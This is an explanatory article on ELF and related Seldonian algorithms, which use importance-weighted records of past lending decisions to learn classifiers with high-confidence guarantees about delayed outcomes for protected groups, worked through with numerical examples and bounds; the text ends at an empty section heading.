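# Learning classifiers with high-confidence fairness guarantees from records of past decisions and their outcomes

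## Fair decisions judged by their later outcomes

A classifier is a computer program that predicts which category a case belongs to from a description of it. Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and employers, colleges and public agencies use them for similar judgments about people. Researchers in fair machine learning study how to keep classifiers from disadvantaging a protected group, such as a race or a sex. Most of them judge a classifier by its predictions alone, but a smaller number judge it by what happens to people afterwards, such as whether loan applicants were better or worse off two years later. That is harder, because nobody can observe a classifier's later effects before using it, and few institutions have a trustworthy model for predicting them. However, an institution may well have records of past cases that include an earlier classifier's predictions and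 the outcomes that followed. Several algorithms published since 2019 learn from such records, with a mathematical limit on the probability of returning a classifier that breaks a fairness rule chosen by the user.

Take a bank with a lending classifier already in use. The classifier predicts whether an applicant will repay, the bank lends or refuses accordingly, and two years later the bank looks up the applicant's savings. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, use this example to introduce their algorithm ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). They suppose that the bank has kept five items for each applicant:

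- the features $X$, such as income and existing debt;
- the label $Y$, here whether the applicant repaid;
- the sensitive attribute $T$, the group that the applicant belongs to;
- the prediction $\hat{Y}^{\beta}$ that the classifier made at the time;
- the delayed outcome $I^{\beta}$, here savings after two years, with larger values counting as better.

The old classifier, $\beta$, is the one the bank used when it made the records. For an applicant with features $x$, it draws the prediction $\hat{y}$ with probability $\beta(x,\hat{y})$, so two applicants with the same features can receive different predictions. The bank has learned the new classifier, $\pi$, from these records but has not yet used it.

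Each record shows a single outcome, the one that followed the decision the bank actually took. An applicant who got a loan and had 3,000 dollars in savings two years later might have had 1,000 without it, or 4,000, and the file contains no trace of either. Running the new classifier over the old file does not help much: it yields new predictions but no new savings figures. Weber and colleagues get around this by giving some recorded outcomes more weight than others, which can work for the average of a group though never for one person. (Labels are a separate difficulty in lending, since an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay. The bank needs labels to make the new classifier accurate, but the savings constraint defined further down makes no use of them.)

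### Static criteria and delayed harm

The usual fairness rules are static fairness criteria, which depend only on predictions or errors and need no savings figures. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates in both groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which means the bank must approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Both criteria appear to protect the group that gets fewer loans.

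Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined whether they do protect it, using a model of a single round of lending. Each applicant has a credit score $x$, which fixes the probability $\rho(x)$ that the applicant would repay. The bank picks a cut-off score for each group. A borrower who repays gains $c_+$ points, a borrower who defaults gets a negative change of $c_-$ points, and an applicant whom the bank refuses keeps the same score. The expected change for a borrower with score $x$ is then

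$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

Adding this up over a group's borrowers and dividing by the size of the whole group gives the group's average change. Liu and colleagues call a positive average improvement, a zero average stagnation and a negative average decline. They also call decline "active harm", to distinguish it from relative harm, which means only that a group does worse than it would have under a profit-maximizing bank.

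In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the probability of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of four fifths. A bank that seeks only profit therefore lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never causes decline as long as its break-even point is the higher of the two. Decline becomes possible when a fairness criterion makes the bank lend below its break-even point in one group.

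An invented population of loan applicants illustrates the mechanism. Group A has 100 applicants, 20 strong and 80 weak. Group B has 400, 280 strong and 120 weak. A strong applicant would repay a loan with probability 0.96, and a weak one with probability 0.5. On average, a loan raises a strong applicant's score by 66 points and lowers a weak applicant's by 37.5. A repaid loan earns the bank 1, and a default costs it 4.

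| The bank's rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average score change in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 70% | +13.2 |
| Maximum profit with equal approval rates | 70% | 70% | −5.55 |
| Maximum profit with equal true positive rates | 78% | 70% | −8.7 |

To equalize approval rates, the bank could lend less in B or more in A. Above 20 percent, each further percentage point of approval adds one weak applicant from A, on whom the bank expects to lose 1.5, and four strong ones from B, on whom it expects to earn 3.2 in total. Lending more in A is therefore the cheaper way to comply. Fifty weak applicants get loans they would not otherwise get, and their expected losses outweigh the gains of the 20 strong applicants in A. If a default costs the bank 10 instead of 4, it expects to lose 4.5 on the weak applicant and earn only 2.24 on the four strong ones. The bank then cuts approvals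 in B to 20 percent, and group A has the same outcome as under profit maximization.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result from a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which they used to model a Black and a white group. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's expected average score, while profit maximization and equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the three rules lowered it. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the bank's costs and the score changes (a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting) were assumptions. The result is evidence that equal approval rates can harm the group they are meant to help under believable numbers, but it doesn't show that any actual lender's policy has done so.

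Fairness criteria can also help the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates improves on profit maximization. They also found settings where the first criterion harms a group and the second helps it, as well as the reverse. If a bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends the group too little to begin with, so a fairness criterion has more room to help. Later work also describes both harms and benefits. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) cites findings that fairness enforced at every round of decisions can still do harm over many rounds. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use lending dynamics adapted from Liu and colleagues to study when a fairer policy is better for both the bank and applicants once the population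 has responded to it. They show that a version of fairness that never lowers any group's approval rate has this effect if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less than refusing them would.

Which of these cases applies to a real bank depends on how a loan affects the borrower, and Liu and colleagues assume this is known, taking the function $\Delta$ as an input. They acknowledge this and argue that nobody can foresee what a fairness criterion will do without a careful model of delayed outcomes. With such a model, they add, the bank might as well drop the static criteria and choose the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within a set limit on lost profit. A believable $\Delta$ for savings over two years would be hard to obtain. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, methods that account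 for the effects of decisions either require knowledge of those effects or learn them by exploration, which means trying out decisions on people. Exploration is hard to defend when it means deciding bail at random. ELF does no new exploration and needs no model of effects, but it does need an old classifier that gave some chance to every prediction the new one might make, so in a sense the exploration must already have happened.

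### A constraint on outcomes and a limit on failure

With delayed outcomes on file, the bank can state its fairness rule in terms of savings directly. Let A be the group it wants to protect and let the threshold $\tau$ be the lowest expected savings it will accept for that group. The constraint function is

$$g(\pi) = \tau - \mathbf{E}\left[I^{\pi} \mid T = A\right],$$

where the second term is the expected savings of a group A applicant if the bank used the new classifier. The constraint $g(\pi) \le 0$ holds exactly when that expectation reaches the threshold. Weber and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ to the group's average savings in the records, so that the constraint amounts to "no worse than under the old classifier". If that average is 2,000 dollars and the new classifier would lead to 2,150, then $g = -150$ and the classifier passes. If it would lead to 1,900, then $g = 100$ and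 it fails.

This kind of fairness is modest because it concerns only a group's average outcome. Individual members can end up worse off, and a group that was far behind the others may stay behind. A bank that wants a stricter requirement can raise $\tau$ and can also add a second constraint of the same form for group B.

The bank cannot calculate $g$, because doing so would take the savings that follow from a classifier nobody has used. It can only estimate $g$ from the records, and the estimate may be off. For this reason the requirement falls on the learning algorithm and allows for a small chance of error:

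$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the set of records, $a$ is the algorithm and $a(D)$ is its output. The user picks the tolerance $\delta$, say 0.05. In words, the probability that the algorithm returns a classifier that violates the constraint is at most $\delta$.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues introduced this form of guarantee in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, November 2019). They warn that readers often mistake what is random in it. The records are random, since a different two years would have brought the bank different applicants. Any given classifier either meets the constraint or does not, with no probability involved. If we drew a thousand such sets of records and ran the algorithm on each with $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at most about 50 runs to produce a classifier that violates the constraint.

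The fairness guarantee must cover the output of the whole procedure, including the search for a classifier. Thomas and colleagues explain that if an algorithm could choose freely among all classifiers that the data support as fair with 95 percent confidence, it might well choose an unfair one, because each candidate has its own small chance of looking fair by luck. With $|\Theta|$ candidates, the probability of ending up with an unfair classifier can be as large as $\min(1, \delta|\Theta|)$, which for $\delta = 0.05$ reaches 1 at only 20 candidates.

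No algorithm could provide such a guarantee if it had to produce a classifier every time. On UMass' *AI Safety*, a website for general readers, the researchers explain that the user may have asked for something impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once, or may have demanded high confidence while supplying little data. The algorithm may therefore return No Solution Found (NSF). By convention this answer counts as fair, which Weber and colleagues write as $g(\text{NSF}) = 0$, because it changes nothing for the applicants by itself. The bank can then keep the old classifier, wait for more records, or accept a lower threshold or a larger tolerance.

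The convention makes most sense when there is an acceptable fallback. Thomas and colleagues say that it suits applications where an existing mechanism already makes the decisions, and that their framework may not be workable where a new decision has to be made regardless. Even for the bank, the convention can make the result look better than it is. If $\tau$ is the average under the old classifier, returning to that classifier leaves the group roughly at the threshold. But if the bank has set $\tau$ higher because it thinks the old classifier served the group badly, No Solution Found still counts as fair even though the group remains below the level the bank called acceptable.

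The option to return No Solution Found also affects how to read $\delta$. Suppose that in the thousand imagined runs the algorithm returned No Solution Found 900 times and a classifier 100 times. Up to 50 of those 100 classifiers could violate the constraint without breaking the guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$. So a bank that receives a classifier knows that its procedure rarely returns an unfair one, but it cannot conclude that this classifier is fair with 95 percent probability. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would meet the guarantee but be useless. Weber and colleagues therefore also prove that, under further assumptions, ELF is consistent, meaning that if a fair classifier exists, the probability that ELF returns a fair one approaches 1 as the number of records grows.

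Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with this kind of guarantee Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who made probabilistic predictions about society. The preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) had already introduced the name and the idea. The aim was to move work from an algorithm's user to its designer. A loan officer, for example, should only have to say what counts as unacceptable and how often it may happen, without knowing which classifiers would cause it.

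Much of what ELF needed was in place by the end of 2019. The classification algorithm in the *Science* article enforced static criteria, such as equal approval rates. The article also presented an algorithm for sequences of decisions, tested on simulated insulin dosing, whose constraint compared expected outcomes under a new policy with those under the old one. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere et al., 2019) presented RobinHood, which gives the same type of guarantee when learning from logged one-step decisions and their rewards. Weber and colleagues combined the classification and reward-based approaches in ELF, which trains a classifier for accuracy against the recorded labels but treats each prediction as an action and each delayed outcome as its reward when it checks the constraint. They describe it as the first classification algorithm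 to give high-confidence guarantees about delayed outcomes without a model of how predictions affect those outcomes. Instead, it assumes that a person with given features, label and group who receives a given prediction faces the same distribution of later outcomes whichever classifier made it.

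## Estimating what an unused classifier would have caused

Suppose half of the applicants in group A have low credit scores and half have high ones. The delayed outcome is 1 if an applicant's savings have grown after two years and 0 otherwise, so the group's mean outcome is the share of applicants whose savings grew. The old classifier approves a low-score applicant with probability 0.4 and a high-score applicant with probability 0.8. For the new classifier, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9.

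In this invented group, loans tend to hurt low-score applicants and help high-score ones. Savings grow for 30 percent of the low-score applicants who get a loan and 50 percent of those who do not. Among high-score applicants, the figures are 70 percent with a loan and 40 percent without. The group's mean outcome under each classifier is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{old:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.4\cdot 0.3+0.6\cdot 0.5)+\tfrac12(0.8\cdot 0.7+0.2\cdot 0.4)=0.53,\\
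\text{new:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.2\cdot 0.3+0.8\cdot 0.5)+\tfrac12(0.9\cdot 0.7+0.1\cdot 0.4)=0.565.
\end{aligned}$$

The new classifier would leave the group better off, but the bank cannot calculate this because it does not know the four percentages. If there were only two kinds of applicant, it could estimate each percentage from its records. But real applicants differ in dozens of features and few share a profile, so the bank would need a model of how loans affect savings.

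Suppose the bank runs the new classifier over 1,000 records from group A. For about 350 applicants, the new prediction differs from the recorded one, so the file doesn't show what outcome the new prediction would have led to. If the bank averages all the recorded outcomes, it gets 0.53, which is the old classifier's figure. If it drops the 350 mismatches and averages the rest, it gets about 0.597, which is wrong for both classifiers because they agree more often about high-score applicants. Those applicants make up 57 percent of the matching records but only half of the group.

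### Weighting the recorded outcomes

Weber and colleagues keep every record and multiply its outcome by an importance weight, the new classifier's probability of the recorded prediction divided by the old classifier's probability of it:

$$\hat I^{\pi}=\frac{\pi(X,\hat Y^{\beta})}{\beta(X,\hat Y^{\beta})}\,I^{\beta}.$$

A decision gets a weight above 1 if the new classifier would make it more often than the old one, and below 1 if less often. The table applies these weights to 1,000 records that happen to match the old classifier's probabilities exactly.

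| Score and decision | Weight | Records | Savings grew | Savings grew, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, approved | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Low, denied | 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| High, approved | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 400 | 280 | 315 |
| High, denied | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 530 | 565 |

The weighted total divided by 1,000 is 0.565, the correct figure for the new classifier. The 300 low-score refusals now count as 400, which is how many the new classifier would have produced. The bank needed only the recorded outcomes and both classifiers' probabilities to calculate this.

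Statisticians had long used this technique, importance sampling, to estimate an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and off-policy evaluation means judging one policy with data that another generated. Weber and colleagues take the method from a follow-up paper, *Off-Policy Temporal Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta, 2001). ELF uses it to judge the new classifier with data that the old classifier generated.

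### The proof and its three assumptions

Weber and colleagues prove that the weighted outcome is unbiased, which means that its expected value within group A equals the group's expected outcome under the new classifier. They need three assumptions:

- Predictions depend only on features. Among people with the same features $x$, the probability of a prediction does not vary with the label $y$ or the group $t$.
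- Among people with the same $x$, $y$ and $t$, outcomes depend on the prediction and not on which classifier made it.
- The classifiers overlap. If $\pi(x,\hat y)>0$, then $\beta(x,\hat y)>0$.

To follow the proof, write $z=(x,y,t)$ for everything recorded about a person before the decision, and $p(z)$ for the probability of drawing such a person from group A. By the definition of an expected value,

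$$\mathbf{E}[\hat I^{\pi}\mid T=A]=\sum_{z,\hat y,i}p(z)\,\Pr(\hat Y^{\beta}=\hat y\mid z)\,\Pr(I^{\beta}=i\mid z,\hat Y^{\beta}=\hat y)\,\frac{\pi(x,\hat y)}{\beta(x,\hat y)}\,i,$$

where the sum runs over every combination of person, prediction and outcome that can occur under the old classifier. Since predictions depend only on features, $\Pr(\hat Y^{\beta}=\hat y\mid z)$ is simply $\beta(x,\hat y)$, and it cancels against the denominator of the weight. That leaves

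$$\sum_{z,\hat y,i}p(z)\,\pi(x,\hat y)\,\Pr(I^{\beta}=i\mid z,\hat Y^{\beta}=\hat y)\,i.$$

The outcomes in this sum still come from the old classifier. The assumption about outcomes lets us replace $\Pr(I^{\beta}=i\mid z,\hat Y^{\beta}=\hat y)$ with $\Pr(I^{\pi}=i\mid z,\hat Y^{\pi}=\hat y)$. The new classifier's predictions also depend only on features, so $\pi(x,\hat y)$ is the probability that a person described by $z$ receives the prediction $\hat y$. Each term is now an outcome multiplied by its probability under the new classifier. Overlap guarantees that the old classifier could have produced every combination that the new one could, so the sum leaves none out and equals $\mathbf{E}[I^{\pi}\mid T=A]$.

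Weber and colleagues state the assumption about predictions for the new classifier, but the proof also uses it for the old one. The bank can design the new classifier to use only the features, but it has less control over past decisions. If loan officers sometimes overrode the old classifier after meeting an applicant, then $\beta(x,\hat y)$ is not the true probability of the recorded decision, and the cancellation fails.

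The assumption about outcomes is plausible for a single applicant. It is less plausible if the new classifier would approve far more people in the same town, because a loan to open a shop may help an applicant less if neighbors get similar loans.

A lack of overlap is easy to miss because decisions the old classifier never makes don't appear in the file, so the bank never has to divide by zero. Suppose the old classifier had refused every low-score applicant in group A. The weighted average would then tend to 0.535 instead of 0.565, because the file would contain nothing about the low-score loans that make up a tenth of the new classifier's decisions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that such gaps can only lower the expected estimate if no outcome is negative. For a fairness constraint, this error is in the safe direction. If outcomes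 can be negative, however, the estimate can be too high. For example, if the bank scored growth as 0 and no growth as −1, the true mean would be −0.435 but the estimate would tend to −0.365. A bank that measures savings net of debt could avoid this by shifting the scale and the threshold together so that the worst possible outcome is zero.

According to Weber and colleagues, many standard classifiers satisfy overlap automatically because they give every possible prediction a positive probability. Neural networks with a softmax layer, which converts scores into such probabilities, are an example. But this helps only if the bank draws its decisions at random from those probabilities. If it approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 80 percent and refuses everyone else, then $\beta$ is always 0 or 1, whatever probabilities the network calculated. Jiang and Xie (2025), in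 *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that operators of systems that make one-step decisions often add a little uniformly random choice so that their data will be usable for importance sampling, which for a lender would mean approving or refusing some applicants at random.

### Rare decisions

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many possible sets of records, but the estimate from any one set can be far off. For group A, the standard error of the weighted average is about 0.018 with 1,000 records. The standard error would have been about 0.016 if the bank had used the new classifier and averaged the outcomes. Weighting adds little error here because the two classifiers make similar decisions.

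Now suppose the old classifier approved a certain kind of applicant with probability 0.01, the new one always approves them, and savings grow for half of those who get a loan. Each approval in the records has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and each refusal has a weight of 0. With 100 records, the estimate equals the number of approved applicants whose savings grew, so it is always a whole number, although the true mean is 0.5. It is 0 about 61 percent of the time. With 1,000 records, the standard error is still 0.22. The bank would need roughly 200,000 records to match the precision of 1,000 outcomes observed under the new classifier.

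*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which uses the same estimator for one-step decisions, also warns of high variance when the recorded probabilities are small. Jiang and Xie give a general bound. If no weight exceeds $C$ and outcomes range from 0 to $V$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error from $n$ records is at most a constant times

$$V\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

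The number of records must grow in proportion to the largest weight, $C$, to keep this bound at the same level. Raising $C$ from 1.33, as in group A, to 100 requires 75 times as many records. If each person faces a sequence of $H$ decisions, the weights multiply and $C^H$ replaces $C$. With a largest weight of 2 at each step, twenty decisions can produce a weight of more than a million. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. ELF avoids it because each person receives only one prediction.

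Large weights can cause real estimation error, not just loose bounds. In *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli derive a lower bound on the error of plain importance sampling, which formalizes why it estimates poorly when the old and new policies are very different. This is a problem for a bank that wants to know whether it should lend more to a group with few approvals in its records.

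One remedy is to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. For the rarely approved applicants, this gives the share of approved applicants whose savings grew, which always lies between 0 and 1. Precup and colleagues (2000) describe this version as biased but often faster and more stable in practice, and the bias vanishes as the number of records grows. ELF does not use it because its fairness test requires a separate unbiased estimate from each record, and a shared denominator makes each record's contribution depend on all the others. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) had to construct a special lower bound for this self-normalized estimate, which they found tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real datasets.

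### Logged and estimated probabilities

The denominator of the weight is a probability, which a file that records only "approved" or "denied" does not contain. Importance sampling, as Precup and colleagues describe it, requires the old policy's action probabilities to be known and explicit, and ELF also takes $\beta$ as an input. The bank can store each decision's probability when it makes the decision, or keep the old classifier working and recompute the probabilities later.

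An error in these probabilities biases the estimate. Suppose the bank believes that the old classifier approved low-score applicants with probability 0.5, when the true probability was 0.4. The weights for low-score applicants become 0.4 and 1.6 instead of 0.5 and 1.33, and the weighted average converges to 0.599 instead of 0.565. If the threshold is 0.58, collecting more records would only make the bank more confident in a classifier that violates the constraint. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) analyzes small multiplicative errors in the weights and finds that the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and that its bias is, to a first approximation, proportional to the size of the error. For rare decisions, a small absolute error in the probability can be a large relative one. If the bank logs a probability of 0.01 as 0.02, it halves the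 weight.

The average weight provides a partial check for overlap and correct probabilities. When both hold, it converges to 1 as records accumulate, as *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) points out. In the example with the wrong probability, the average weight for group A tends to 1.06. In the earlier example, where the old classifier refused every low-score applicant, it tends to 0.9. An average that stays away from 1 in a large file therefore suggests a problem, but an average close to 1 does not rule one out, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

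If nobody logged the probabilities, the bank can estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the recorded decisions from the features. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the old policy from the same data used for the evaluation often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities, because it corrects for chance variation in the recorded actions. Suppose the old classifier happened to approve 220 of the 500 low-score applicants instead of the expected 200. With the true probability of 0.4, the weighted records represent 110 approvals and about 373 refusals. With the observed rate of 0.44, they represent 100 approvals and 400 refusals, which is the split the new classifier would produce.

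That finding concerns only the average size of the error, however, which is not enough for a guarantee. In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) proved that estimates of the old policy that take a person's earlier history into account reduce the variance in large samples but increase the bias in finite ones. Weber and colleagues' proof does not allow for this bias, because it treats $\beta$ as known. A bank that estimates $\beta$ may well get a more accurate figure for the new classifier. But the limit on the probability of an unfair result then holds only approximately, and only if the model of past decisions is close to correct.

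### From estimates to proven bounds

An estimate of 0.565 is of limited use to a bank unless it knows how far off the estimate might be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh wrote in 2015 that existing off-policy methods for sequences of decisions gave no measure of confidence. Their method takes a set of records and a confidence level, such as 95 percent, and returns a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls this the high confidence off-policy evaluation problem.

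The main obstacle was the size of the weights. In one test with a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the true performance was known to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards from 100,000 runs averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on this maximum, gave a 95 percent lower bound of −5,831,000. Thomas and colleagues reduced every weighted reward above a cap to the cap itself. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound for the capped rewards is also valid for the original ones. They chose the cap using a twentieth of the data and computed a lower bound of 0.154 from the rest.

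They also tried the method on an advertising problem, using a simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The new policy earned about 12 percent more clicks than the old one, but they needed 2 million simulated user histories to establish with 95 percent confidence that it was better. Few lenders have that many records for one group. However, each history involved 20 decisions, and users clicked on fewer than 1 in 200 advertisements. A bank that makes one decision per applicant and measures savings instead of rare clicks could need far fewer records.

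Proofs of such bounds are intricate enough that a mistake in a handwritten one could go unnoticed. *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses HOL4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, to verify that importance sampling is unbiased, that Hoeffding's inequality holds, and that the two together give a valid confidence bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected reward is no lower than the estimate minus a margin that depends on $\delta$, the number of records and the range of the weighted rewards.

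Earlier proofs by hand covered discrete actions, such as approving or refusing, and continuous ones, such as a dose of insulin. Yeager and colleagues also covered mixtures of the two. A bank that sets loan amounts would produce such a mixture if many applicants received exactly zero and the others received amounts from a continuous range. They wrote about 10,000 lines of code, spending around two person-months on the proof of Hoeffding's inequality and around three on off-policy evaluation. They reported "no big surprises" because the proof assumed little beyond overlap, bounded weighted rewards and well-formed probability distributions.

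A single loan decision fits Yeager and colleagues' framework as a sequence of length one. In that framework, a policy chooses its action from the observation alone, and the same action in the same situation leads to the same distribution of rewards under every policy. These are in effect Weber and colleagues' assumptions about predictions and outcomes. Yeager and colleagues built them into the definition of the problem, so the HOL4 proof establishes what follows from them, not whether any bank's records satisfy them. UMass' *AI Safety Research* page describes the result as a machine-checked proof of some of the safety components in Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms. The proof does not cover ELF's search for a classifier or any software that computes the weights, and Yeager and colleagues left verifying a working program to future research.

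## How the algorithm chooses and tests a classifier

ELF uses the weighted outcomes twice, first to search for a suitable classifier and then to test the one it has found. It takes this design from Thomas and colleagues, whose algorithms of 2019 also chose a classifier with one part of the data and tested it with the rest. Given the records, the old classifier, a threshold $\tau$ and a tolerance $\delta$, ELF goes through four steps:

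1. Split the records into a selection set and a test set.
2. Search for the classifier that is most accurate on the selection set among those that look likely to pass the test. This is the candidate.
3. From the test set alone, compute an upper bound $U$ on the candidate's $g$.
4. Return the candidate if $U$ is at most zero, and No Solution Found otherwise.

ELF tests one candidate per run. If that candidate fails, the algorithm does not go back for the second best.

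Suppose the bank has 10,000 records, a quarter of them from group A. If it splits them as Weber and colleagues did in their experiments, with 60 percent in the selection set and 40 percent in the test set, it would have 1,500 group A records for the search and 1,000 for the test. The outcome is again 1 if an applicant's savings grew and 0 otherwise. The bank sets $\delta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.53$, the group's mean under the old classifier. We treat this mean as known, although a real bank would have to estimate it. The new classifier from the earlier example has a true mean of 0.565, so its $g$ is −0.035 and it meets the constraint.

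### The search for a candidate

For each classifier it considers, ELF turns every group A record in the selection set into an estimate of $g$, which is $\tau$ minus the weighted outcome. It averages these estimates to get $\bar g$ and adds a margin, in order to predict the bound that the test will produce later:

$$U^{+} = \bar g + 2\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}}\;t_{1-\delta,\,n_{\text{test}}-1}.$$

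Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, $n_{\text{test}}$ is the number of records in the test set, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$ and a large test set. If $U^{+}$ is below $-\xi/4$, a small negative number, the classifier's cost is its loss, such as the share of labels it predicts wrongly. Otherwise the cost is $\ell_{\max} + U^{+}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss of any available classifier on the selection set. ELF picks the classifier with the lowest cost.

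The table shows three invented classifiers, with $\ell_{\max} = 0.40$, $\xi/4 = 0.001$ and a margin of 0.030 for each.

| Error rate | Weighted mean for A | $U^{+}$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.520 | 0.040 | 0.440 |
| 12% | 0.550 | 0.010 | 0.410 |
| 15% | 0.565 | −0.005 | 0.150 |

ELF chooses the last classifier even though it makes the most errors. The second also seems to improve on the old classifier, but by too little for the test to confirm. Its cost is still lower than the first's, so the search can rank these two failing classifiers by how close they are to passing.

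The factor of 2 in the margin allows for lucky estimates. Without it, the search would overestimate how likely candidates are to pass and would propose too many that later fail. Weber and colleagues say they chose the factor empirically, following earlier Seldonian algorithms, so no theorem supports it.

In the printed algorithm, the predicted margin depends on the size of the whole test set, but the actual test can use only the records from group A. The bank's test set has 4,000 records, 1,000 of them from group A, so this difference exactly cancels the doubling of the margin in the search, and both margins are about 0.030. For a group that makes up a tenth of the records, the predicted margin would be about a third smaller than the real one. The algorithm would then return No Solution Found more often, but it would not be more likely to return an unfair classifier, because the fairness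 guarantee doesn't depend on how well the search works.

### Two upper bounds

For the test, ELF computes fresh estimates of $g$ from the $m$ group A records in the test set. Let $\bar g$ and $\hat\sigma$ now stand for their average and standard deviation. Weber and colleagues offer two ways to turn them into an upper bound:

$$U_{\text{Hoeffding}} = \bar g + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},\qquad
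U_{t} = \bar g + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\;t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality and the bound based on Student's t-test both require the records to be independent draws from the same population. Hoeffding's inequality also requires every estimate to lie between two known numbers, $a$ and $b$. Under these conditions, it holds for any number of records and any distribution. The t-test bound does not need $a$ and $b$, but it holds exactly only if the average of the estimates follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem implies that this average is approximately normal when there are many records.

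In the example, the largest weight is 4/3, so the weighted outcomes lie between 0 and 4/3 and $b-a$ is also 4/3. Suppose the sample mean happens to equal the true mean of 0.565. The candidate then passes if the margin is no larger than 0.035. For Hoeffding's inequality, this means

$$m \ge \frac{(4/3)^2\,\ln 20}{2\,(0.035)^2} \approx 2{,}174 .$$

The standard deviation of the weighted outcomes is about 0.572, so the normal approximation to the t bound requires

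$$m \ge \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.572}{0.035}\right)^2 \approx 722 .$$

With the 60/40 split, the bank would need about 5,400 records from group A in total for the first bound and about 1,800 for the t bound. These figures give the candidate only an even chance of passing, because the sample mean falls below the true mean about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing with the t bound, the bank would need about 1,650 test records from group A.

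Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest estimate that could occur, even if the file contains no such case. In the earlier example, approvals of the rarely approved applicants have a weight of 100, so a margin of 0.035 would require about 12 million test records, however few such applicants there are. The t bound depends instead on the observed spread of the estimates, so it requires far fewer records but is less safe.

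An extreme case shows how the t bound can fail. Suppose every applicant is of this rarely approved kind, and the bank scores growth in savings as 0 and no growth as −1. Half of those who get a loan see no growth, so a classifier that approves everyone has a true mean of −0.5, which violates the constraint if the threshold is −0.3. The only records that show this are approvals followed by no growth, which make up one record in 200. A test set of 100 records has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Every weighted outcome is then 0, the standard deviation is 0, and $U_t = -0.3$, so the classifier passes. The algorithm would return an unfair classifier in at least 61 percent of runs, despite a nominal tolerance of 5 percent. Hoeffding's bound would be about +11.9 for the same records, so the algorithm would return No Solution Found. Shifting the scale so that the worst outcome is 0 would also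 help, because a test set without informative records would then give an estimate of 0, below the threshold of 0.7.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as appeals to the central limit theorem. ELF with the t bound is quasi-Seldonian, and Weber and colleagues used it in all their experiments. They defend the choice by noting that scientists commonly rely on t-tests, even in high-risk medical research. This argument is fair when the sample is large and no weight is extreme, so a bank should check its largest weights before trusting a t bound.

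### Proof of the guarantee

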